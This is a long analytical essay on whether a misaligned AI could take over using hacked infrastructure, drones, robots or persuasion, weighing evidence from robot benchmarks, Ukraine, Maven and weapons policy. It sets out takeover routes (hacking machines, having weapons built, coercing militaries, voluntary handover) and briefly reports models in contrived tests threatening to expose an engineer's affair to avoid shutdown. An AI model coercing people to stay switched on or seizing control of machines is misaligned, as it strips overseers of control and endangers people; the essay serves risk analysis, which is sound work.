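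Practice at restoring services is probably the strongest reason to expect that an attack would fall short of catastrophe. On 28 April 2025, a cascading failure cut off power to nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal within seconds. Investigators did not attribute it to a cyberattack. Grid operators had plans for restarting from nothing, and by the next morning they had restored power almost everywhere. Electricity companies also repair storm damage every year. They have crews who know the equipment, and agreements to borrow more crews from neighbouring companies.

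Experience with storms applies only partly to cyberattacks. Unlike a storm, an attacker can return to break what crews have just repaired, and operators may not know whether they can trust their instruments after an attack. Lending crews to a neighbour works only when the lender is not in trouble too. Preparation is also uneven. GAO lists contingency planning among the weaknesses that the CrowdStrike outage exposed, and according to the Associated Press, smaller organisations such as hospitals and water treatment plants can take years to build up their defences.

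Dubber and Lazar recommend dividing networks into separate segments, keeping paper or offline copies of critical records, and making sure staff can run water and energy systems by hand. None of these measures requires predicting what the AI will do or matching its skill. They add that much existing infrastructure lacks them because fallbacks cost money or because owners trust their outer defences. The Ukrainian crews could end the 2015 blackout in hours because their substations still had manual switches. A utility that removes such switches to save money may have no equivalent way to recover.

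## What AI-controlled drones and robots can do

An AI that controlled drones and robots could use them to kill the staff who would otherwise restore a power supply by hand, or to keep them away from the switches. To cause a catastrophe this way, it would need a great many machines that can work or fight with little human help. Humanoid robots are currently too few and too clumsy. Armies buy drones by the million, but people still do most of the work of getting them to a target.

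### Four meanings of "autonomous"

Manufacturers and journalists call a machine autonomous if it does any of four different things without a person:

- It steers itself, like a camera drone that holds its position in the wind and flies home when its battery runs low.
- It recognises a target, which means that software picks out a tank or a person in a camera image and follows it as it moves.
- It chooses whom to strike, by selecting one of the targets it has found and attacking without asking anyone.
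- It plans a mission, working out from a general aim where to go, which machines to send and what to do when something goes wrong.

A machine can have one of these abilities without the others. A cruise missile steers itself for hundreds of kilometres, but to coordinates that a person entered. Since the 1980s, some warships have carried guns that can detect incoming missiles and shoot at them without a person approving each shot. A machine therefore doesn't need to be intelligent to attack without permission. The robot scenario depends much more on planning than on this ability, because an AI would have to keep thousands of machines working towards one goal for weeks.

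What a drone can do also depends on its software. Most military drones that steer or follow targets by themselves use a small program on an onboard chip. It does one job, reacts in a fraction of a second and needs no radio link, but it cannot make a plan. A general-purpose model such as GPT-6.2 Astra can interpret an order and recover from surprises, but it is slow and far too large to run on a small drone, so it has to send commands from a data centre. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on general-purpose models that operate robots as tools, lists this delay and poor reliability as current limits and predicts that engineers will overcome both.

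A general-purpose model could also give the orders while narrow software on each machine handles the flying or walking, much as a human commander doesn't need to know how to fly every aircraft.

### From camera images to movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns a robot's visual input and a person's instructions into movement. According to *ActionCache* (2026), most VLAs combine a model that already relates images to text with an added part, the action head, that predicts movements.

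Suppose the instruction is to put a cup on a shelf. At time *t*, the VLA receives the latest camera images, the current positions of the robot's joints and the instruction. It then predicts a whole series of actions at once, called an action chunk. *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026) writes a chunk of *H* actions as

*A* = [*a*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*+1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>*t*+*H*−1</sub>],

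where each *a* gives target positions for the robot's arms and instruments. If the robot performs 50 actions a second and *H* is 50, one chunk lasts one second. The robot carries out the chunk, takes new pictures, and repeats the process until the cup is on the shelf. Predicting many actions together makes the movement smoother than predicting them one at a time, according to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review that covers drones as well as two-armed robots.

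Many recent VLAs produce the chunk by a method called flow matching. The action head starts with random numbers and adjusts them in several steps until they form a sensible movement, much as some image generators turn noise into a picture. It learns which adjustments to make from many recorded examples, which people have to supply. An interviewee in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes someone remotely operating a robot through the same task hundreds of times before a model learns it.

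A general-purpose language model can also control a robot, and how well depends heavily on what it has to control. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested several models at Anthropic in July. When the models had to command a robot arm's movements directly, they completed 0 to 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. They did much better when they supervised a vision-language-action model (VLA) or another trained controller.

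The models were also far too slow to control a legged robot's joints in real time. Such a robot needs about 83 corrections a second to keep its balance, but the models could issue only one command every few seconds. The researchers therefore paused the simulation while the models generated each command. Even then, no model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor.

Two months later the models were better but still unreliable. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) ranks GPT-6 Astra first among 43 systems on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark. GPT-6 Astra beat 40 systems designed for robots, but its success rate was only 22.48%, and 4% on tasks that required precision. GPT-5.5's success rate was 0.88%.

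*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) reports that Astra scored 48% on a selection of RoboDojo tasks when it shared control with a vision-language-action model. Astra used about 12 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt with shared control, and nearly 23 million with direct control.

### Car parts at Mercedes-Benz

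Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Google DeepMind announced on 10 November 2026, is a vision-language-action (VLA) model for robots ranging from tabletop arms to full humanoids. In a trial with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik, it controlled the arms and hands of Apollo 2 humanoids on production lines in Hungary and Germany, while a second model kept track of the overall job. The robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the project as a proof of concept.

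The 96% success rate is impressive for a real factory, but it's hard to interpret. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from a Chinese technology news service, notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose the trial's length, the number of attempts or the speed of the line. It also matters what counts as one success. If the figure refers to single brackets, a robot placing 20 of them would get all 20 right only 44% of the time, unless it noticed and corrected its mistakes.

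A production line is also an easy place for a robot. The parts come from a short list, the bins stay in place, the floor is flat, the lighting is good, and technicians are nearby if the robot gets stuck. Success rates in Google DeepMind's laboratory varied much more between tasks. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), from another Chinese outlet, 智东西, gives 93% for closing the lid of a toolbox, 75% for taking down a hanging mug and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The previous model had scored 0%, 29% and 0% on the same tasks.

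Progress in coordinating robots and adapting to new ones may matter more for the robot scenario. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* says that the preceding version, Gemini Robotics 2, could already coordinate several robots and adapt to an unfamiliar machine within a few hours. An AI that could do this would not need to find many identical robots. But the article also says the robots are slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks.

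### A simulated humanoid, and real arms

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested whether general-purpose models could control a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and light industrial tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts, each with a different room, lighting and layout.

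GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes: walking to a goal, playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart. Astra succeeded in about a third of its attempts at the other six tasks. Nearly every model failed to load a dishwasher, and together the models got only five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts. In the laundry task, no model ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

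Simulations leave out many of the difficulties of running real robots. In a simulation, motors don't overheat, cameras don't get dirty, and falls cause no damage. Software can only approximate how cloth folds or how a wet plate slips. The simulation can also be reset after each failure, while a real robot has to continue from whatever situation its failure created.

Models score lower in tests on physical robots, but the tasks differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable. The robotics company XDOF had models control two-armed robots in 16 tasks, repeating each task 30 times. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), also from the Chinese technology press, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

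On RoboDojo's physical robots, the best language model fully completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks. According to *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) by Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, each completed task costs about $115 and takes about half an hour. At that price, a robot army would be very expensive to operate.

But the cost could fall quickly. Playground calculates the odds that the best system at a given time outscores a fixed older one. These odds doubled about every five months for two years, and since September they have doubled about every five weeks. If the faster pace continues for a year, the best system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks, taking three minutes and costing $12 for each. At the older pace, it would complete about a quarter of them.

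Three months is a short period from which to forecast a year, and much of the jump came from two models released within eight days of each other. Still, both models control robots much better than their coding scores would predict. Playground suggests that AI companies may have begun to train their models specifically for robots. If so, more rapid gains are likely, because they have only just started.

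Nobody in these tests tried to stop the robot by moving the dishes, blocking the door or pushing it over. A robot guarding a data centre against people who want to shut the centre down would face active resistance, so even a perfect score on household tasks wouldn't measure how well it could fight.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

An armed drone may have attacked people without an operator's approval as early as 2020, during Libya's civil war. The drone, the Kargu-2, is a small loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM. It can wait in the air for a target and then crash into it with an explosive. Forces allied with the government in Tripoli had the Kargu-2 when they drove back the troops of the rival commander Khalifa Haftar.

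A UN panel of experts wrote in March 2021 that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating troops and their supply convoys in Libya. The International Committee of the Red Cross reproduces the passage in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. According to the panel, weapons such as the Kargu-2 "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between operator and weapon. Many news reports took this to be the first time a machine had decided by itself to kill a person.

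The panel's report does not establish that a Kargu-2 attacked anyone autonomously. It says that remotely piloted aircraft *or* autonomous weapons attacked the convoys, without specifying which did what. It describes how the weapons were programmed, but the Kargu-2 also has a manual mode, and the passage does not show which mode the operators used in a particular attack. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), from the US military academy at West Point, notes that the panel did not say for certain that such a weapon had killed anyone. A press report in the AI Incident Database adds that the finding takes up only a brief passage of a 548-page document. STM, the manufacturer, has denied that the drone can strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. STM has a commercial interest in the answer, but nobody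 has yet published evidence that would settle the matter.

Even if the drone did choose its own victims, people chose the battle, took the drone there and launched it. The case would show that a machine can select a target, which is a serious legal and moral problem, but it would be weak evidence that a machine can run a military campaign.

### Automatic guidance in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced much better evidence about armed drones. A pilot usually flies a small attack drone by watching live video from its camera. Radio jamming can cut the pilot's connection to the drone, and hills or buildings often block it as the drone descends, so many pilots lose control in the last few hundred metres before the target.

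Automatic last-stage guidance solves this problem. A human pilot chooses a target and marks it on the screen while the connection still works, and software on the drone then follows the target and steers into it by itself.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. An army would need one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten. Wartime estimates like these don't come from controlled trials, and the results probably vary with the weather, the target and the jamming. But if they are even roughly right, cheap software lets an army hit several times as many targets with the drones it already has.

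Drones with such guidance were still a small minority in 2024, when Ukraine bought roughly 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of its total. The numbers then grew, and in July 2025 the company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year. Both armies also have a simpler way to avoid jamming: they connect the drone to its pilot with many kilometres of thin optical cable. This keeps a person in control until impact and reduces the pressure to automate.

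### Swarms

A swarm is a group of drones that share information and divide work among themselves. Drone light shows, some with more than ten thousand drones, aren't swarms because each drone follows a preprogrammed path.

Swarms in combat have been much smaller. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than a hundred times, usually with three drones and never with more than eight. People chose the target, one drone scouted the route, and the other two decided between themselves when to drop their bombs and which would go first. The operation took three people instead of the nine it would have needed without the software. In January 2026, Chinese state television showed a test in which one soldier supervised more than 200 drones, but a televised test is weak evidence of how a swarm would cope with jamming and losses.

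Coordination itself is probably not the main obstacle. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face divided tasks among hundreds of participants without a human organiser. But they exchanged text over a fast, reliable network, while drones in a battle often cannot communicate at all.

### What people still do

Software has automated a drone's flight better than the rest of its work. Before the flight, somebody has to assemble the drone, charge its battery, attach the explosive and carry the drone to within range of the front, since most small attack drones can fly for well under an hour. In a typical Ukrainian crew, one person flies while others navigate and prepare the munitions. Most attack drones are destroyed when they hit, so the crew needs a steady supply.

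Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 shows that people can carry out a drone attack from far away, but that it can take many of them. Trucks carried 117 drones close to the bases, and the drones took off by remote command. The operation took about a year and a half to prepare, and according to President Zelensky each drone had its own pilot.

Humanoid robots similarly depend on people to recharge and repair them. The Unitree G1 runs for about two hours on a battery. Some of this work is already being automated. The Chinese company UBTech demonstrated a humanoid in 2025 that changes its own battery, and docking stations can recharge surveillance drones without anyone present. Repair will probably take longer to automate, because replacing a damaged motor in a robot's hand requires the kind of precise manipulation that robots are worst at. An AI that lost its human technicians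 might keep its machines running for days or weeks, but would struggle to do so for a year.

### How many machines there are

The market research firms Omdia and IDC have counted humanoid robots, and the International Federation of Robotics counts factory robots. The drone figures come from governments, which have reasons to exaggerate them.

| Machines | Number |
|---|---|
| Humanoid robots shipped worldwide, 2025 | About 13,000 (Omdia) to 18,000 (IDC) |
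| Industrial robots in operation worldwide, end of 2024 | About 4.7 million |
| Military drones made in Ukraine, 2024 | About 2.2 million |
| Drones supplied to Russian forces, 2024 | More than 1.5 million |
| Drones acquired by the US Army per year, as of late 2025 | About 50,000 |

The world's humanoid robots could not overpower a medium-sized army, even if they all worked perfectly and obeyed one AI. Even if production grew tenfold, factories would make well under 200,000 a year. Karnofsky's argument assumes several hundred million copies of an AI system, so nearly all the copies would have no humanoid body to control. The millions of industrial robots are stronger, but most are arms bolted to a factory floor. They would be more useful for building other machines than for fighting, provided that something brought them parts.

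Military drones are the only machines in the table that exist in large numbers and can kill people at a distance. They are also cheap. The Sting, a Ukrainian drone that shoots down other drones, costs about $2,100, and its maker builds 10,000 a month. The US Army said in November 2025 that it wanted at least a million drones within two to three years.

Armies at war use up drones so quickly that they have far fewer at any one time than are produced in a year. If Ukraine's drones lasted an average of two months between leaving the factory and exploding, its 2024 output would amount to a stock of about 370,000. A country at peace can store the drones it buys, so it may eventually have a larger stock than a country at war, although the batteries age and the software needs updates.

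## How an AI could gain control of armed or working machines

Every drone and robot already has an owner, so an AI would first have to get control of them. Jake Steckler, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI who once commanded a US Army aviation company, describes how this might happen in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026) and argues that it is unlikely. In his account, an AI could take over weapons that armed forces already own, have new ones built, or induce armed forces not to fight back.

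An AI could take over existing weapons by breaking into them, or people could put it in charge of them. Better computer security would help only against the break-in, so the two cases need separate treatment.

### Breaking into machines

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) name three threats to national security from AI: rival states, terrorists, and AI systems that escape human control. They warn that an AI in the third group could hack robots to gain a physical foothold. Without robots, an AI can affect the physical world only through people and equipment that computers already control.

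For hacked robots to bring about a catastrophe, four things would have to be true:

- Capable robots are in use in very large numbers.
- An outsider can reach their software, preferably through something that many of them share.
- The AI can operate them well once it is in.
- Their owners cannot switch them off in time.

There is good evidence that outsiders can reach the software in these machines. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers showed they could interfere with a moving Jeep from miles away. In 2024 hackers took over robot vacuum cleaners in several American homes and shouted insults through the speakers. RAND raises the possibility that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. But it expects robots to do more good than harm in most settings, and thinks existing security practices could reduce the danger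 if manufacturers and owners applied them properly.

The other three conditions don't hold yet. Humanoid robots are still few and clumsy, and they soon stop if nobody recharges them. The shortage of good robots is mostly what prevents a robot takeover today, and that protection will weaken as sales grow. Factory safety rules may not replace it. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* explains that those rules rely on engineers being able to map a robot arm's movements in advance and put a cage around the arm. This doesn't work for a household robot that makes up its plan as it goes.

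Military equipment is more dangerous than household robots and much harder for an AI to access. Steckler points out that US forces generally keep it under guard and off the internet, and that people operate it. As a company commander, he was responsible for roughly $400 million worth of attack helicopters, reconnaissance drones, vehicles and small arms. He says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Most drones that armies now call "AI-enabled" have human pilots, and crews load the larger ones onto catapults.

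This is one former officer's testimony, but it is hard to dispute as a description of today's equipment. Isolation from the internet is never perfect, as the damage to Iran's nuclear equipment showed. However, sabotaging an isolated machine is much easier than commanding it. To run a fleet for weeks, an AI would need crews willing to keep launching the machines and a lasting connection to each one.

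### Having machines built

An AI that could not take existing weapons might try to get new ones built. Steckler lists three ways it could do this: building autonomous factories, taking over factories that are already automated, or persuading enough people to do the work. All three require materials, parts and time, and the AI would have to avoid being stopped until it had produced a force able to defeat an army.

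*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, shows how hard it is even for the Pentagon to obtain unmanned machines. American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. Some electronic parts for motors come from only two or three suppliers worldwide, with long waits. A company that builds unmanned ships has to compete for engines with builders of AI data centres, who want them for generators. An AI trying to build its own machines would face the same shortages, and it would also have to explain its orders or hide them.

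However, one case in the study shows that a small organisation with money can sometimes field a weapon quickly. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and its attack drone was flying in combat less than a year later. But SpektreWorks was working for the US government, and it is unclear how many drones the company could make.

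No factory today turns raw materials into drones or robots without human workers, so an AI could not build them alone. It would need human help at many points along the supply chain for a long time, so this route depends heavily on persuading or paying people.

### Getting armed forces to stand down

An AI would not need to defeat an army if it could keep that army from fighting, and Steckler considers two ways it might do so. It might threaten, extort or persuade political or military leaders until they ordered their forces to stand down, or it might control something so dangerous, such as a nuclear arsenal, that resisting seemed too risky.

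In the first version, the AI must be able to manipulate leaders, and their subordinates must obey. The US armed forces have more than two million troops, some at about 750 bases abroad. An order to give in to a machine would have to pass through many officers, any of whom might refuse it or ask for confirmation.

There is no public evidence that any country has let an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in a non-binding statement that humans should keep control of that decision. Nuclear command has also been slow to modernise. The US system used 8-inch floppy disks, a 1970s technology, until 2019. The Nation (2026) treats AI in nuclear control as a separate issue from autonomous weapons, which seems right because one bad decision about nuclear weapons could kill millions of people without any robots.

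### Handing control over

In *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Khursheed argues that armed forces might voluntarily hand control to AI systems. The systems would then need no break-in, factory or threat. Steckler quotes a similar account from Ajeya Cotra, in which governments and militaries come to depend on systems developed by rogue agents inside an AI company.

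Competition gives countries a reason to hand control to AI, because a country that keeps people in charge may fear losing to one that doesn't. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state that loses control of its AI while rushing for superiority endangers every other state, but they also call AI-enabled weapons increasingly essential to military strength. They describe human control over AI-assisted command as a "wicked" problem, one that can't be solved by purely technical means.

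A handover would become catastrophic only if four conditions held at once. Armed forces would have to let general-purpose AI direct their machines, not just advise the people who do. They would have to lose the ability to return to human command. The machines would have to be able to keep fighting with few people to launch, supply and repair them. And the AI systems in charge would have to be misaligned in a way that made them act together against the people they served.

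Governments are bringing general-purpose AI into their armed forces. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes Senator Elissa Slotkin telling officials from the US military services that they all use Anthropic's AI. In June 2026, President Trump told agencies in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". None of this shows that a model commands any weapons. If agencies all relied on one supplier, a fault in its model could affect them all at once, but the memorandum makes this less likely by requiring them to buy from several.

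#### Why armies change slowly

Steckler doubts that the US military could hand over control quickly even if its leaders wanted to. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about thirty years after machine guns had made mounted troops obsolete. In a more recent example from his Carnegie study, the Army began developing a new fitness test in 2013 and didn't settle on one until June 2025.

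Drones have had similar trouble. In 2023 the Biden administration promised that its Replicator programme would deliver several thousand autonomous systems within two years, but it had delivered only hundreds by its August 2025 deadline. The branches of the military controlled the money and chose the aircraft, and most of the drones they bought were a model that cost about $100,000 each and had performed poorly in Ukraine.

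Steckler sorts the obstacles to adopting AI into eight groups and asks which would remain in a total war against an equally powerful opponent such as China.

| Obstacle | Example | In a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Image recognition works about 30% worse on small onboard computers than in the laboratory | Money and talent would help, but the hardest problems might remain |
| Culture | The Army spent a decade pairing helicopters with an unsuitable drone | Would give way after early resistance |
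| Bureaucracy | Replicator had to use the services' existing contracts | Would speed up |
| Politics | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an outdated drone | Would be among the first to fall |
| Industry | Dependence on Chinese parts | Output would rise, but some parts would still be missing |
| Testing | An unmanned helicopter first flew in 2013 and was cleared for use in 2019 | Would speed up, down to some minimum of reliability |
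| Integration | In 2024 a warship's captain postponed an AI update because he was unsure of it in combat | Would stay difficult |
| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Would persist in the near term |

The essay and the study share an author, so they aren't independent opinions. But others agree that the Pentagon is adopting AI slowly. CFR's *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argues that a recent reorganisation would add bureaucratic barriers. War on the Rocks, an online magazine on military affairs, warns that without more staff, computing and policy work, AI use will stay confined to a few early-adopter offices.

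Steckler's study is more credible as evidence of delay because he wrote it to help the Pentagon adopt AI faster and had no reason to welcome the obstacles. But it covers only the United States. Steckler thinks China has invested in what the US military finds hardest, and an AI could do great harm without every army handing it control.

#### Whether war would speed it up

A common argument is that armies change quickly when they must. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, writes that new military technology used to spend years in trials and minor roles, but suggests that AI may be different. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that the competitive pressure of war may push armed forces to remove people from decisions, even if they don't want to. He calls the possible result a "battlefield singularity",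 a point at which combat becomes too fast and complex for people to follow. He expects this to take decades.

Competition is already having some effect in peacetime. In September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants it working in an initial form by 1 October 2027. That timetable is fast by Pentagon standards. The new command needs legislation, but the officials in charge wrote that if Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has. The headquarters will still have to find the drones, spare parts and trained people.

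Ukraine is the best test of how much war can speed up the adoption of autonomous systems. It cut the time for testing and approving an unmanned system from a year or two to as little as two weeks. Yet after more than three years of fighting for survival, it still trained over 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, because people outperformed the autonomous systems available. This suggests that war removes political and bureaucratic obstacles much faster than technical ones. Ukraine's experience is a weaker guide to the late 2020s, because the software that held it back is improving quickly.

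So the reply works well against the claim that armed forces will be slow to authorise and buy autonomous weapons, but less well against the claim that these weapons need crews and supplies, because no government can remove that need by decree. It doesn't address whether the AI would be misaligned, though buying weapons in haste could make that harder to find out. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut its weapons-testing office's staff by nearly 74%. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper on military AI that proposes new rules to Congress, argues that the conditions for meaningful human oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. If that is right, an army that bought in a hurry could not easily add missing controls later.

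### Maven and the school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 gives the strongest reason to doubt that human control is a reliable safeguard. US forces chose targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 so that drone crews would not have to search through video themselves. The system still relies mainly on image recognition, but it has recently begun using large language models, including Anthropic's Claude.

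An official at the US agency for satellite imagery and mapping said image recognition had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that Claude had raised it to 5,000. Steckler cites these figures and a total of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days. That is about 340 a day, so the military could apparently identify targets far faster than it could attack them. The number of strikes therefore depended on aircraft, munitions and people's decisions as well as on AI.

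One strike hit a school in the city of Minab. Steckler says it killed more than 175 children and teachers, while Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) puts the number of children killed at about 120. The cause is in dispute. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to The Next Web, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

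These explanations could all be partly true. If an old record still listed the building as a military site, a human planner using that record might have made the same mistake. In that case, the problem with the AI-assisted system would be that it moved too fast for anyone to check. Palantir and Anthropic have a commercial interest in the answer, and some officials would prefer to blame the software. Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders can't tell how much the AI contributed.

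No published account suggests that an AI selected the school for purposes of its own. People started the war, chose its aims and approved the strikes, so Minab is not an example of an AI acting autonomously. But it does raise the question of how good a safeguard human approval is at such speed. Suppose twenty officers are on duty at all times to check proposed targets. With 100 targets a day, an officer could spend nearly five hours on each. With 1,000 a day, that falls to 29 minutes, and with 5,000, to less than six.

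#### Advice and command

Relying on AI advice is different from putting an AI in command. Maven does not fly the aircraft or load the bombs. If the military switched it off, targeting would slow down, but every unit would still answer to a human commander. If an AI commanded the machines directly, switching it off might disable the army, and a misaligned AI might not obey an order to stop.

In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, reasoned that a real attack would be far larger and correctly treated the report as a false alarm. Scharre asks what an AI would have done in his place. The false report did no harm because the system only advised Petrov, and he had the time and authority to reject its advice.

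An AI that only advises can come close to being in command if people approve nearly everything it proposes. A misaligned targeting system might then choose who dies in a war that people are already fighting, which could be a terrible crime. But the officers who approve its proposals would surely notice if it proposed bombing their own capital. For the handover scenario to happen, armed forces would have to go well beyond Maven and let AI use weapons without human approval across a large part of the force.

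### Rules on autonomous weapons

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which the Biden administration last revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every strike. Steckler calls the policy loose by design, because what counts as appropriate is largely subjective. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the directive sets no specific testing procedures for AI.

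Trump's memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, and the 2023 wording still applied in August. He wants the new version to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. Some Democrats in Congress fear it will weaken human control. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that he did not want the Pentagon to move so fast that nobody thought about the consequences.

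The memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable an AI system that troops depend on, or to change it substantially without the government's knowledge and approval. This would make it harder for anyone who had taken over an AI company, including a rogue AI, to alter military systems through that company. But it would also prevent the developer from shutting down a model it had found to be dangerous, unless the government agreed. Stopping the model would then depend on the military's ability to notice the problem and act on it.

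Contracts offer only modest protection. Google supplies AI to the Pentagon under a classified agreement, according to a Fudan University analysis that draws on a Reuters report. The agreement states that the AI should not be used in autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision and control, but Google has no right to veto the government's lawful decisions.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional arms. Decisions there need consensus, so a single country can block them. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the UN General Assembly for further talks, and Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has called such weapons "politically unacceptable" and asked for a treaty by 2026, but no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. Countries also disagree about what to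 ban. In 2022 China proposed banning only weapons that have every feature on a list, including that nobody can stop them once they have started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would barely restrict them.

The law on AI that only advises soldiers is also unsettled. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes the legal safeguards for both autonomous weapons and AI decision support as a work in progress. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have covered Maven, because people approved its targets. Such a ban could make a handover less likely by keeping people involved in the decisions that matter most to the scenario. But it would not stop an AI from breaking into machines, and inspectors would struggle to enforce it because a software change can turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one.

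The safety frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in 2025 set thresholds for dangers such as help with biological weapons and the automation of AI research, but none set a threshold for controlling robots or drones. The omission was reasonable when general-purpose models could hardly move a robot arm. It is harder to defend now that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds in most attempts to control a simulated humanoid, because a company without a threshold has not decided in advance what it would do if its next model were much better at this. Google DeepMind did add a threshold in September 2025 for models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

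## How well AI systems persuade and manipulate

An AI that could get people to do what it wanted would not need to hack infrastructure or control robots. Since late 2024, researchers have tested how close current systems come to this on more than 100,000 volunteers. In written conversation, AI now shifts opinions further than champion debaters do, but it is still far from being able to talk any person into any belief or action.

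### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines "persuasion" as any influence meant to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. The paper divides persuasion into types according to how each type treats a person's ability to reason.

Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves people free to weigh them. For example, a chatbot might show a smoker how much longer people live if they quit. Manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness. A chatbot would be manipulating a lonely user through guilt if it told them that only a heartless person would end the conversation.

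Coercion restricts a person's choices, often through a threat. For example, a system might threaten to reveal an engineer's affair unless it is left switched on, as models have done in contrived tests. The victim may reason perfectly well and still give in.

Some cases are hard to classify as persuasion or manipulation. Suppose a chatbot argues for a new tax by making 37 factual claims in 15 minutes, all true and all in favor of the tax. It has made no threats, but nobody could check so many claims in that time, and the reader may give way to the sheer number of them. The most persuasive AI systems work roughly this way, except that some of their claims are false.

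Persuasion and manipulation are very different morally, but the difference matters less in this scenario, because an AI that persuaded people with honest arguments would still have their support.

### Better than whom?

In October 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Whether he was right depends on what counts as superhuman. It could mean being more persuasive than an average person, who has had little practice at changing strangers' minds, or more persuasive than professionals such as debaters and fundraisers. It could also mean super-persuasion, the ability to convince most people of almost anything in one conversation.

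Super-persuasion is an absolute standard, and no human is known to have met it. An AI could therefore be more persuasive than every human professional and still fail to convince most of its audience.

### What makes a model persuasive

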